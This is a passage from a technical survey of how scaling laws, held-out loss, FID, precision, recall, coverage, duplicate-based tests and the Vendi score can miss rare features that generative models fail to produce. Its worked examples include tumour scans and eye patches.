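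This theory conflicts with Grace's expectation that learned systems make small errors throughout. It implies that every model leaves out whole components, and that scaling up limits the omissions to rarer ones. Both views predict that the gaps shrink as data grow.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. Each subtask was to determine whether three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, roughly in order of frequency. The average over all subtasks fell smoothly, so a smooth loss curve can result from many sudden gains.

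Their evidence from real language was weaker. They examined about ten million tokens of held-out text with the Pythia models, which range from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once. The researchers suggested that most tokens depend on several skills, but acknowledged that learning might simply be gradual. They then grouped 10,000 tokens according to how training on each would change the smallest network, and treated the groups as skills. Group sizes fell with rank as a power law with exponent 1.24, where the theory predicted 1.08. They estimated that the measured exponent is uncertain by at least 0.2, so this result does little to distinguish their theory from its rivals.

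Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, reached the same law for data by a more general route. They treat a domain as a list of independent patterns whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, the power law that describes word frequencies. A pattern with frequency *p* remains unlearned if it never appears among *D* training examples, which happens with probability (1−*p*)^*D*. The same formula gives a tester's chance of missing a rare feature. If a pattern must appear several times to be learned, the boundary between learned and unlearned patterns moves, but the law's exponent stays the same.

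In their account, model size, data and training time each set such a boundary, and the most restrictive one determines the loss. A missing tumour might therefore mean that the model needs a larger network, longer training or more scans. But *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes, in its version of the skill theory, that repeated passes over the same text create no new rare skills, which would limit the benefit of longer training. Zou and colleagues tested their predictions on an artificial task with 1,000 tokens, and the measured curves matched closely. They had built the Zipf distribution into the task, however, so the match supports their derivation but doesn't show that language or photographs have the same structure.

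A third derivation needs no list of skills. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that distant words help to predict the next one, but only weakly. In their account, the correlation between two tokens shrinks with the distance *n* between them as *n*^(−β), and the uncertainty that more context could remove shrinks as *n*^(−γ). A text of *P* tokens can reveal only correlations stronger than about 1/√*P*. Setting *n*^(−β) equal to 1/√*P* gives the longest distance a model can use, which is proportional to *P*^(1/(2β)). The remaining loss above the floor is therefore proportional to

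$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

They measured β from word counts and γ from the losses of well-trained models at different context lengths. The predicted exponent was 0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short artificial stories, and 0.141 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained models on different amounts of each text and found exponents consistent with both predictions. This is a stronger test than a fit, because they did not use the scaling curves to choose the prediction. However, the test covers only small datasets and useful distances of a few tens of tokens, and the prediction is not wholly independent of the networks it describes, because they used trained models to estimate γ.

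On this account, a model trained on too little data mainly lacks long-range connections, and could lack them even between common words. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite work in which a power law appears although the data contain no power law. So the shape of a scaling curve alone cannot show which features a model is missing.

An average loss curve can hide when a model learns individual tokens. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual held-out tokens, each in its own context, across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. Most of each token's improvement came in a short interval, and repeated runs learned the same token at similar times. The distribution of these times accounted for the shape of the overall curve. On average, models learned tokens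 later if they were rare or needed a long context to predict. They learned ordinary web text, books and papers before code.

These results support both frequency and distance as causes of the learning order, and they are the best evidence that rare things are learned late in real training. But they are averages over groups of tokens, and a token's frequency is not the same as a feature's frequency. A sentence about a rare disease may consist entirely of common words. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the skill theory mostly ignores how skills build on one another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency only under plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, and most large models use more elaborate ones. Frequency is therefore a good rough guide to what a model will lack, but it does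 not reliably predict when the model will learn a particular feature.

### How little one rare feature adds

Suppose that some feature matters in one token out of 100,000, and that a model has not learned it. Each time the feature matters, the model gives the correct token a probability about 150 times too low, which costs 5 extra nats. The effect on the average loss is

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000}\times 5 = 0.00005 \text{ nats}$$

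A model can have a good loss while completely lacking the feature. If the average loss is near 2 nats, the missing feature accounts for only 0.0025% of it. A developer could not detect this from the loss, even in principle, without knowing the entropy to the same precision. Sampling error alone would hide it in most tests. If losses on individual tokens have a standard deviation of 2 nats, the developer would need more than 6 billion held-out tokens for an effect of this size to reach two standard errors.

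But if a model lacked 10,000 such features, each affecting different tokens, the omissions would affect a tenth of all tokens and raise the loss by 0.5 nats, which any developer would notice. So a large fall in loss is good evidence that a model has learned much of the tail, though it is of almost no use for judging whether the model has learned about one particular tumour or minority opinion.

The loss is much more informative when a tester computes it only on the tokens where the feature matters. Ten million held-out tokens would contain about 100 of these. With the same spread of 2 nats, their average loss has a standard error of only 0.2 nats, so an excess of 5 nats would be clear. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work that finds breakthroughs on particular groups of examples that the mean loss conceals. A high loss on a small group may mean that the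 model lacks the feature, or that the tokens are hard for any model to predict, like a stranger's name. If larger models do much better on the same tokens, at least part of the loss was reducible. The tester still has to know which tokens to pick out, and rare facts need separate tests.

### When a better loss comes with less independent samples

Test loss can also fall while a model's samples depend too heavily on the training data. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) found this in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, using small greyscale portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained diffusion models on separate sets of 1,024 faces and generated images from each model using the same noise. If two models have learned only what is true of faces in general, they should turn the same noise into nearly the same face.

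The models became more alike early in training, but their outputs began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum, and the generated faces took on features of the nearest faces in each model's own training set. The generated faces were not copies. A standard test for copying flags an image if it is less than a third as far from its nearest training image as from the second nearest, and it flagged fewer than one image in a thousand. Developers commonly stop training at the minimum test loss because they take it as the point of best generalisation. Here that rule selected a model whose outputs were already biased towards its own training faces.

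To learn why, Garnier-Brun and colleagues built artificial data for which they could compute the ideal answer exactly. They used a tree of rules to generate sequences of 16 symbols, so that some patterns linked neighbouring symbols and others linked distant ones. The models learned the short-range patterns first, and these came out the same in models trained on different sequences. When there were too few data to determine the longest-range patterns, each model approximated them from its own training sequences. The approximation was still better than ignoring the patterns, so the test loss kept falling as the bias grew.

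The researchers also split the loss into the distance from the ideal answer and a term for leaning towards particular training items. This second term averages zero on unseen data, so it does not affect the test loss, but a model can lower its training loss by leaning towards those items. In another experiment, they added noise to sequences and had the model remove it. When the test loss was lowest, the model restored training sequences more often than unseen ones, although it had also become better at restoring unseen ones.

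The biased phase was longer with 5,000 sequences than with 12,000, and with 70,000 the bias was negligible. The researchers tested only small models, not large image generators or language models. The mechanism should matter most where examples are scarce, including for rare features in a large dataset. A hospital's model might be trained on thousands of ordinary scans but only twelve with a particular tumour, and then generate that tumour only as variations on those twelve. Its loss could still be excellent, and a tester counting tumours could find the right number.

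A developer can look for the problem by training two models on separate halves of the data and comparing what they generate from the same noise. Each model is trained on only half of the examples, so the test exaggerates the bias of a model trained on all of them.

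## Comparing generated and real images with a single distance

A GAN has no held-out loss, and a diffusion model's loss is a poor guide to how its images look, so researchers usually judge an image generator by comparing a large set of its images with a large set of real ones. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Martin Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. A lower FID means a closer match. It needs only the images, so it works for any kind of generator. FID does not always improve when the loss does. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that averaging several diffusion models generally improved the loss but did not reliably improve FID.

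### Computing the distance

Comparing images pixel by pixel works poorly, because shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels changes almost every pixel value without changing what the photograph shows. FID instead uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a separate trained network produces to represent an image. The network is Inception-v3, a classifier trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, and its embedding has 2,048 numbers.

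The tester runs both sets of images through this network. For each set, the tester averages the embeddings to get a mean, μ, and computes a covariance matrix, Σ, which is a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns. The diagonal of the table records how much each number varies from image to image, and every other entry records how far two of the numbers rise and fall together. With *r* for real and *g* for generated, the formula is

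$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The mean term is the squared distance between the average real embedding and the average generated embedding. It is large when the generated images as a whole have shifted away from the real ones, for example towards brighter or simpler pictures.

The covariance term compares the variety of the real and generated images. Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and the power of 1/2 is a matrix square root. If the embedding were a single number, with standard deviations σ*r* and σ*g*, this term would be σ*r*² + σ*g*² − 2σ*r*σ*g*, which equals (σ*r* − σ*g*)². It therefore grows when generated images vary either less or more than real ones. When the embedding has many numbers, the term also grows if they vary together differently than they do for real images, so it would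 detect mismatched earrings if the embedding recorded each ear separately.

If the embeddings in each set followed a normal distribution, FID would equal the smallest average squared distance that the points of one set would have to move to turn it into the other. Real embeddings are not normally distributed, and FID uses only their means and covariances.

The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, so estimating it takes many images. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, point out that the estimate breaks down with 2,048 images or fewer and that researchers usually use 10,000 or 50,000. Small samples also inflate the score. Hao Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared two sets of real images from CIFAR-10, so the distance should have been close to zero. It was 24.3 with sets of 2,000 images and 1.99 with sets of 25,000. An FID computed from 5,000 images therefore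 can't be compared with one computed from 50,000.

### Omissions that the formula barely registers

Two sets of images can be very different and still have a distance of zero. Suppose the embedding is a single number, and half the real images have the value −1 and half have +1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1. A model that draws values from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 has an FID of 0, although most of its images fall between the two real groups, where there are no real images.

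The same can happen with combinations of features. Suppose hats, glasses and beards each appear in half of all real portraits, and every real portrait has either none of them or exactly two. If a model adds each one independently, half of its portraits will have a combination that no real portrait has. Yet each feature and each pair of features will appear at the right rate, so if the embedding had one number for each feature, the distance would again be 0. FID can catch mismatched pairs, such as the earrings, but not errors that appear only in combinations of three or more features.

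Rare groups do affect the distance, but very little. Take one direction in the embedding and suppose that 99.9% of real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 along it. The other 0.1%, perhaps scans with a rare tumour, have the same spread but lie ten standard deviations away. Together, the real images have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of about 1.049. A model that reproduces everything except the rare group has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so its distance is

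$$(0.01-0)^2+(1.049-1)^2\approx 0.0025$$

For comparison, real validation images from ImageNet score 1.68, nearly 700 times what the omission adds. Researchers normally report FID to two decimal places, so the omission would not show. The exact figure depends on the units of the embedding, and would be a quarter as large if the ordinary images had a standard deviation of 0.5. Ten standard deviations is also a generous assumption. If the rare group were only three standard deviations away, leaving it out would add about 0.00003.

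The FID penalty for leaving out a small group is roughly proportional to the square of the group's frequency. Leaving out a group that is 1% of the data, again ten standard deviations away, adds about 0.18, some 70 times as much as leaving out the 0.1% group. The training loss penalizes leaving out a feature in proportion to the frequency itself, so FID gives even less weight to rare features than the training loss does.

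### Generators that score better than real photographs

On ImageNet, the usual practice is to generate 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 kinds of object, and compare them with the training photographs. This fixes the class proportions in advance, so the score doesn't measure whether a model would produce the classes at the right rates by itself. The 50,000 validation photographs, which developers don't train on, score 1.68 rather than zero because they are a different collection from the training photographs.

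Many recent generators have an FID of about 1.5 or lower. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, call this a paradox, because people can still tell the generated images from real ones. But a generator can get a lower FID than new photographs by matching the means and covariances of the training set more closely than the photographs do, and this doesn't require any single image to look real.

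Yang and colleagues then took generators that other researchers had already trained and trained them further to minimise the distance directly. A reliable estimate of the distance needs tens of thousands of images, far too many to process at each training step, so they kept a running average of the generated images' statistics and used only the latest batch of 1,024 images to adjust the model. After this training, pMF-H, a model with 935 million parameters that produces an image in a single pass, reached an FID of 0.72.

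To find out whether the images had really improved, Yang and colleagues measured the distance with six different embedding networks. Three were classifiers or networks that learned from images alone (ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE), two had learned to match images with captions (SigLIP and CLIP), and the sixth was Inception. The raw distances are on very different scales. The baselines in the formula that *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* (2026) gives for this kind of score range from 0.04 for MAE to 56.87 for ConvNeXt. They therefore divided each network's distance for the generated images by its distance for the validation images and averaged the six ratios, so real validation images score 1 by definition.

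| Images | FID | Ratio with Inception | Ratio with CLIP | Average ratio over six networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| pMF-H before the extra training | 2.29 | 1.37 | 11.68 | 6.87 |
| pMF-H trained on the Inception distance | 0.72 | 0.43 | 10.27 | 4.86 |
| pMF-H trained on the Inception, SigLIP and MAE distances | 0.77 | 0.46 | 5.77 | 1.89 |

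The model with the best FID was therefore still almost five times as far from the training photographs as real images are, on average. Training on three networks brought the average ratio down to 1.89, but the ratio varied widely between networks. It was below 1 for Inception, ConvNeXt and MAE, and 5.77 for CLIP, which was not used in training. For another model, JiT-H, training on the Inception distance alone improved FID from 1.97 to 0.72 but worsened the average ratio from 7.66 to 10.18.

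People's judgments agreed with the broader measure. Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of three-by-three image grids, all of the same kind of object, and asked which grid looked more realistic. Across 2,929 votes, people preferred the generators with extra training on three networks to the original versions in all three model families. However, they still preferred real photographs to the best generator's images, which is good evidence that images can have an FID below 1.68 without passing for real. The votes don't measure completeness, because people can't tell from a grid of nine images whether a kind of image is missing.

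Later models have narrowed the gap. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation*, replaced the single bell curve with a mixture of several, which can represent separate groups of images, and brought pMF-H's average ratio down to 1.45. They trained with the same three networks as Yang and colleagues did, so the training directly reduced three of the six distances in that average. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that their version of pMF-H had an average ratio of 1.74 over all six networks but 2.50 over the three not used in training.

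### Images optimised to lower the distance

Chen showed how far FID can depart from what people see. He started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their embeddings matched those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but they scored 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. Both scores are large because the sets are small, so they can't be compared with the 1.68 for validation images. The noise also had an advantage over the real photographs, because Chen optimised it against the same photographs he used to score it.

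The effect occurs with larger samples too. Chen also built an artificial set of 2,500 embeddings with two separate clusters and the same mean and covariance as a real set, which extends the −1 and +1 example to 2,048 dimensions. The artificial set had a distance of 0.003 from the real set, whereas another 2,500 real images had a distance of 19.5.

Berthet and colleagues achieved a low FID with images that had no visible variety. They made 4,096 copies of a single image and altered each one slightly so that the embeddings would have the mean and covariance of a real dataset. The changes were too small to see, yet they reduced FID to 11% of its starting value.

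A generator that never trained on FID is unlikely to produce such images, but milder versions appear once a generator does train on it. Gao, Zhou and colleagues took a finished generator and learned one noise pattern to add to all of its images. The pattern left visible marks but improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56. They also continued to train a different generator on the Inception distance, and over 25,000 steps that distance fell by 29% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. When Yang and colleagues deliberately trained too hard on Inception-based scores, FID was 2.09, but the images had unnatural colours and the average ratio rose to 50.66. Because of this overoptimisation, a score loses most of its value as evidence once a developer has trained on it.

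### Choosing the real images

FID also depends on which real images the tester compares with. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, and varied the number of noise-removal steps from 15 to 50. More steps generally raised the images' scores on ImageReward, a learned measure of how much people would like an image. FID also improved when they compared the images with two collections of faces, but it got worse with ImageNet, and with COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of varied everyday photographs. The results still depended on the dataset when they replaced Inception with DINOv2, or FID with KID, another distance between sets of embeddings.

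Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how tightly the real images cluster in the embedding, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between datasets. That figure is suggestive at best, since it comes from only six datasets and one generator. They recommend comparing with a concentrated collection, such as faces, or reporting how spread out the collection is.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026), a follow-up, shows why FID got worse on COCO. The distance is a sum of contributions from perpendicular directions in the embedding, so Lee and Kim could calculate each direction's share. At 50 steps the FID was 14.6, and one of the 2,048 directions accounted for 24% of it. That direction also accounted for two thirds of the rise in FID as the number of steps increased. They used CLIP to match directions to descriptions and found that this one mostly represented how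 simple the composition was. The generated images had moved towards single subjects and away from cluttered scenes. Along another direction, which mixed brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor settings, the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real photographs.

The rise in FID was misleading for someone who wants one attractive picture, but it correctly indicated that the model's output was incomplete, because the model was producing too few cluttered scenes and too narrow a range of settings. ImageReward scores images one at a time, so it could not have detected either problem. Lee and Pak also found that on varied collections FID followed recall, a measure of coverage, more closely than precision, a measure of fidelity. A tester who cares about completeness should therefore ignore the advice to use a concentrated collection and choose real images as varied as the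 domain.

### Uses, embeddings and baselines

FID is still good at finding large omissions. Chen compared it with seven other methods on samples of 200 real images, using embeddings reduced to 128 dimensions. When he left out two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, FID detected the difference 93% of the time, more often than any other method. It did equally well when he left out 100 of the 200 classes in a larger collection. But when he kept every class and reduced variety by moving all the images 5% closer to their average, FID detected the change only 8% of the time.

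FID is also useful for following one model through training, or for comparing similar models that have not trained on it. Berthet and colleagues propose MIND, a measure for such comparisons that takes less computation. It projects the embeddings onto random directions, sorts the values in each set, and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. With 5,000 images, it ranks models about as well as FID does with 50,000. In one dimension, MIND would also have detected the difference in the −1 and +1 example, giving 0.40 before scaling instead of 0. With 2,048 dimensions, however, averaging over random directions dilutes a difference that exists along only one dimension, so MIND is no better than FID for finding a rare tumour.

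The choice of embedding should depend on which features matter, since a feature that the network doesn't represent can't affect the distance. Inception was trained to tell kinds of object apart, which doesn't require it to represent an eye patch. The equivalent distance for video has a well-known problem of this kind. It usually uses a network trained to recognise actions, and Lee and Kim describe earlier work in which it hardly penalised flickering clips as long as the individual frames looked realistic. Using a different video network made the distance much more sensitive to flicker. For images, DINOv2 and CLIP are sensible additions to Inception, provided that the developer has not trained on them. Reporting the ratio for each network is better than reporting only the average, because an average of 1.89 can include a ratio of 5.77.

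A score means little without a baseline from real images. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) reports every FID beside two distances between real batches of scans. One compares two batches of the same class, which shows how much of the distance is ordinary variation. The other compares healthy scans with diseased ones, which shows how large a difference the disease makes. The baseline must be computed with the same number of images and the same software as the score. Even programs that both use Inception can give different distances, and *Align the Pair, Not the Sample* notes that its Inception distance is not the official FID.

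Before looking at any generated images, a tester can check whether omitting a particular feature would noticeably increase the distance. The tester takes two sets of real images, removes every image with the feature from one, and measures the distance between them. If it is no larger than the distance between two complete sets, a good score is no evidence that a model produces the feature. For a feature as rare as one image in 10,000, the removal will almost certainly make no noticeable difference. The tester should then search for the feature directly in the 50,000 generated images, which are enough to make its absence statistically significant.

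## Measuring how much of the real variety is covered

FID combines fidelity and coverage in one number, so a poor score doesn't show whether the images look wrong or whether some kinds are missing. Researchers have therefore developed separate measures for the two. Most place real and generated images in the same embedding space and check which ones lie close together.

### Precision, recall, density and coverage

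Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published the usual versions of precision and recall in 2019, and Muhammad Ferjad Naeem and colleagues added density and coverage in 2020. All four metrics begin by drawing a ball around each image in a set, just large enough to reach its *k*-th nearest neighbour in the same set, so the balls are smaller where images are more crowded.

Suppose the embedding is a single number and six real portraits lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 and 11. The portraits at 10 and 11 show an eye patch. With *k* set to 1, the ball around each real portrait has a radius of 1, so the ball around the portrait at 3 runs from 2 to 4. A model generates six images, at 0.5, 1.2, 1.8, 2.5, 3.5 and 6. The image at 6 is malformed, and none of the six shows an eye patch.

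Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball around a real image. Only the malformed image falls outside all of these balls, so precision is 5/6. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball around a generated image. The ball around the malformed image runs from 3.5 to 8.5, because its nearest generated neighbour is 2.5 away. The four ordinary portraits are inside at least one ball and the two eye patches are not, so recall is 4/6.

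Density is the average number of real balls that contain a generated image, divided by *k*. The counts are 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, so density is 1.5. Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image, here 4/6.

If the malformed image had been at 8 instead of 6, its ball would have run from 3.5 to 12.5 and covered both eye patches. Recall would have been perfect, even though the model never generated an eye patch.

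| Measure | What it counts | Malformed image at 6 | Malformed image at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Generated images inside a real ball | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Recall | Real images inside a generated ball | 4/6 | 6/6 |
| Density | Average number of real balls around each generated image, divided by *k* | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Coverage | Real balls that contain a generated image | 4/6 | 4/6 |

The same thing happens with real embeddings. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) progressively removed kinds of image from a generated set of brain scans. Recall rose at all twelve layers of the embedding network, because the remaining scans were further apart, which made the balls around them larger. Coverage fell at all twelve layers. Its balls depend only on the real scans, so removing generated images can never increase it.

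Precision and density have the opposite weakness, because an unusual real image has a very large ball. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) examines ResFlow, a model with a density of 2.47 on CIFAR-10, where a perfect model would score about 1. The balls of four real photographs, including a camouflaged cat and a toy ship on a stand, each contained more than 10,000 of the 50,000 generated images. More than 48,000 of the 50,000 real images had balls that contained no generated images. When Salvy and colleagues limited the size of the balls, the model's fidelity score fell to 0.00.

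### What a coverage score means

Even a perfect model doesn't reach 100% coverage. A real image is uncovered only if its *k* nearest neighbours, among all the other real and generated images, are all real. If the model is perfect and the two sets are the same size, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so the probability of this is about 1/2^*k*. With the common choice of *k* = 5, such a model covers about 97% of real images.

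The same reasoning shows how little coverage falls when a model makes some kind of image too rarely. If the model produces images near a real one at a fraction *f* of the correct rate, the chance that it covers that image is about

$$1-\left(\frac{1}{1+f}\right)^{k}$$

With *k* = 5, a model that generates one kind of scan at half the correct rate still covers 87% of the real examples of that kind. At a tenth of the correct rate, it covers 38%, but generating ten times as many images would raise that to 97%. Testers should therefore use real and generated sets of the same size and distrust coverage scores reported without the set sizes.

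Coverage can also miss the loss of a very small group. If a real set contains only three portraits with eye patches, the fifth-nearest real neighbour of each is an ordinary portrait. Their balls then extend into the region of ordinary portraits, where generated images are plentiful, so the eye patches may count as covered. With *k* = 5, a group needs at least six members in the real set before its balls can stay within the group. For a feature that occurs in one portrait in 10,000, the real set needs about 60,000 portraits to contain six examples on average.

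### Duplicates and the birthday test

A generator's own repetitions also reveal something about its variety. In *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (2018), Sanjeev Arora, Andrej Risteski and Yi Zhang used this idea in a test based on the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is just over one half, although there are 365 days to choose from. Similarly, if a model chooses evenly among *M* images, the chance that a batch of *s* images contains a repeat is about

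$$1-e^{-s^2/(2M)}$$

If half of all batches of 500 faces contain two that are practically identical, *M*, the effective number of distinct faces, is about 180,000. The model could produce more faces than that, because real generators produce some faces more often than others, which makes repeats more common. A model that produced one face a tenth of the time would have repeats in almost every batch, however varied the rest of its output was.

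*Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) reports that the test suggested GANs of the time could produce only a fairly small range of images, as one would expect when training penalises omissions so weakly. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in most image generation. Using improved versions of density and coverage, Salvy and colleagues found that diffusion models outperformed GANs on all four image collections they examined.

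Checking a batch of samples for repeats can show that a model has too little variety, but not that it has enough. A generator could produce a billion different faces, none with an eye patch, and a batch of ordinary size would still contain no repeats.

### The Image Retrieval Score

Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, count repeats against the training set instead. They match each generated image to its nearest training image in an embedding, then count how many different training images have at least one match. Their ideal is a model that picks one of the *N* training images at random each time. After *n* samples, such a model would be expected to match this share of the training set:

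$$1-\left(\frac{N-1}{N}\right)^{n}$$

A model that chose evenly among *N* training images would reach 63% of them after *N* samples, 86% after 2*N* and 95% after 3*N*. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so reaching 95% would take nearly four million generated images. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid generating that many by using a smaller sample to estimate the share the model would eventually reach. They find the number of training images that would make the observed count of distinct matches most likely if the model chose evenly among them. With 50,000 samples and ideal matching, a model that could reach every ImageNet photograph would produce about 960 repeats, and one that could reach only 77% of them would produce about 1,250.

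Dombrowski and colleagues matched real photographs to the training set, using twice as many as it contained. The formula predicts that they would reach 86% of the training images, but they reached between 41% and 73%, depending on the embedding and the measure of distance. Some training images are matched far more often than others, which makes even real data look repetitive. To correct for this, the researchers divide a model's score by the score of a set of real photographs, and they call the result the Image Retrieval Score.

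In a test that removed classes from a real set of ImageNet photographs, the score fell roughly in line with the number of classes left, from 100% with all 1,000 present. Recall levelled off at about 0.8 and coverage at 0.97, as expected from the arithmetic above.

Dombrowski and colleagues then scored 13 generators on ImageNet, using 50,000 images from each. The models were MAR, which generates an image in successive parts, and the diffusion models LDM, ADM, DiT and EDM-2, the last in six sizes. Each model received the class labels.

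| Model | Image Retrieval Score | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 16% | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| DiT-XL/2, two resolutions | 21% and 23% | 0.27 and 0.34 | 0.86 and 0.85 |
| ADM | 44% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| MAR, small to large | 45%, 56%, 64% | 0.67 to 0.72 | 0.96 |
| EDM-2 XS, S, M, L | 46%, 59%, 65%, 71% | 0.65 to 0.70 | 0.95 to 0.97 |
| EDM-2 XL | 77% | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| EDM-2 XXL | 75% | 0.71 | 0.97 |

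No model scored above 77%, but all of them date from 2024 or earlier, so newer generators could score higher. Within both MAR and EDM-2, the score rose substantially with model size, except among the largest models. Recall hardly changed, so this score is better evidence that scale improves variety.

The 77% score for EDM-2 XL depends on both which kinds of images the model can produce and how evenly it produces them, so Dombrowski and colleagues go too far in interpreting it as the share of the data that the model has properly learned. Their estimate assumes that a model samples evenly from the images it can produce. A model that could produce every kind of image, but produced half of the kinds ten times as often as the other half, would repeat itself more than the estimate assumes and score about 60%, although nothing was missing. The remaining 23% is therefore some mixture of kinds that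 EDM-2 XL never produces and kinds it produces too rarely.

The score has other limitations. Every image has a nearest training image, so a malformed picture counts as a match just as a good one does. A model that only copied its training set would be ideal by definition. Scores can also exceed 100%. The researchers built a generator that takes the embedding of a training photograph as its instruction, and it scored 151% on a collection of faces. This shows that the generator spread its output more evenly than real photographs do, but not that it covered more than all of the real variety.

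### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng proposed in 2023, estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains without comparing it with real data. The tester fills a table with the similarity of every pair of items, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical, and divides it by the number of items. The table's eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, add up to one and act as the shares of separate kinds. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

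$$\mathrm{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

A set with five copies of one picture and five of an entirely different one has a Vendi score of 2. With nine copies of the first and one of the second, the score is 1.38. If the second picture made up only one item in a thousand, the score would be 1.008, so rare kinds barely raise the score.

Farnia and colleagues compared the scores of real images with those of images from well-known generators. The real images scored higher than those from every generator in the table below.

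| Collection | Real images | Most varied generator | Least varied generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,534 | ADM, 2,280 | BigGAN, 1,655 |
| Faces (FFHQ) | 513 | StyleGAN-XL, 344 | Efficient-vdVAE, 153 |
| Bedrooms (LSUN) | 275 | DDPM, 239 | StyleGAN, 197 |

The shortfall was between 10% and 70%, and it also occurred outside GANs. On faces, the diffusion model LDM scored 295, below the GAN StyleGAN-XL. When the comparison was repeated with four embeddings, generated images never had more variety than real ones.

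One possible cause, they suggest, is that a finite training set has less variety than the population it comes from. Statisticians have long known that this is true of simple categories. If a population has *r* kinds, the entropy of a large sample of *n* items is too low by about (*r* − 1)/(2*n*). For 1,000 equally common kinds and 10,000 items, the shortfall is 0.05 nats, so a tester would count about 951 effective kinds instead of 1,000. Farnia and colleagues prove a related result, that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. For real photographs, the score was still climbing at 20,000 images, beyond which the calculation takes too much computation. A generator that matched its training set perfectly would therefore have less variety than the population.

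They also trained models on smaller sets. StyleGAN-XL's score on ImageNet fell from 2,203 with the full training set to 1,432 with half of it and 255 with a tenth. Over the same range, coverage fell only from 0.96 to 0.93, while recall fell from 0.74 to 0.42.

This experiment shows that scarce data reduce variety, but it only weakly supports the finite-sample explanation. A program that copied photographs at random from a set of 100,000 would repeat only about 9% of its images in a batch of 20,000, so its score should be much closer than 255 to the score of real photographs. With the full ImageNet set, fewer than 1% would be repeats, yet the generators fell short by at least 10%. Most of the loss must therefore come from the model's failure to reproduce the variety in its training set. Farnia and colleagues also note that the models trained on small sets did not replicate those sets well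 enough to recover their variety.

One remedy is to give some generated images more weight than others, choosing weights that raise the Vendi score while keeping the weighted set close to the original. This raised BigGAN's score from 886 to 947 and brought the weighted set slightly closer to the real images. Reweighting only changes the balance among existing images, so it can't add a kind of image the model never produced.

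### Medical scans

Measured coverage is low for medical images. Nishankar and colleagues took a diffusion model pretrained on celebrity faces and trained it on 38,781 brain scan slices from 1,251 patients with tumours. They compared 500 generated slices with 500 real ones, each from a different patient, in the embedding of a network trained on radiology images. They judged the generated slices close to the real ones in fidelity, but the generated slices covered only 38% of the real set.

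The reference scans came from the collection the model was trained on, so the model failed to cover even scans in its training data. By the formula above, a perfect model would cover about 97%. The paper's abstract attributes the 38% to a set of real scans, but its introduction attributes it to the diffusion model, which fits the paper's other findings.

Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the samples are plausible one by one but not varied enough. Part of the gap could also come from a slight flaw shared by every generated scan. If they were all a little too smooth, for example, they could all sit just outside the balls around the real scans, and coverage would be low even if no kind of scan were missing. The same embedding network, at its final layer, separated generated slices from real ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.819, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A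 tester can investigate by looking at the uncovered real scans. If most of them show large tumours, the model probably fails to generate large tumours, but if they look like a random selection, a general flaw is more likely.

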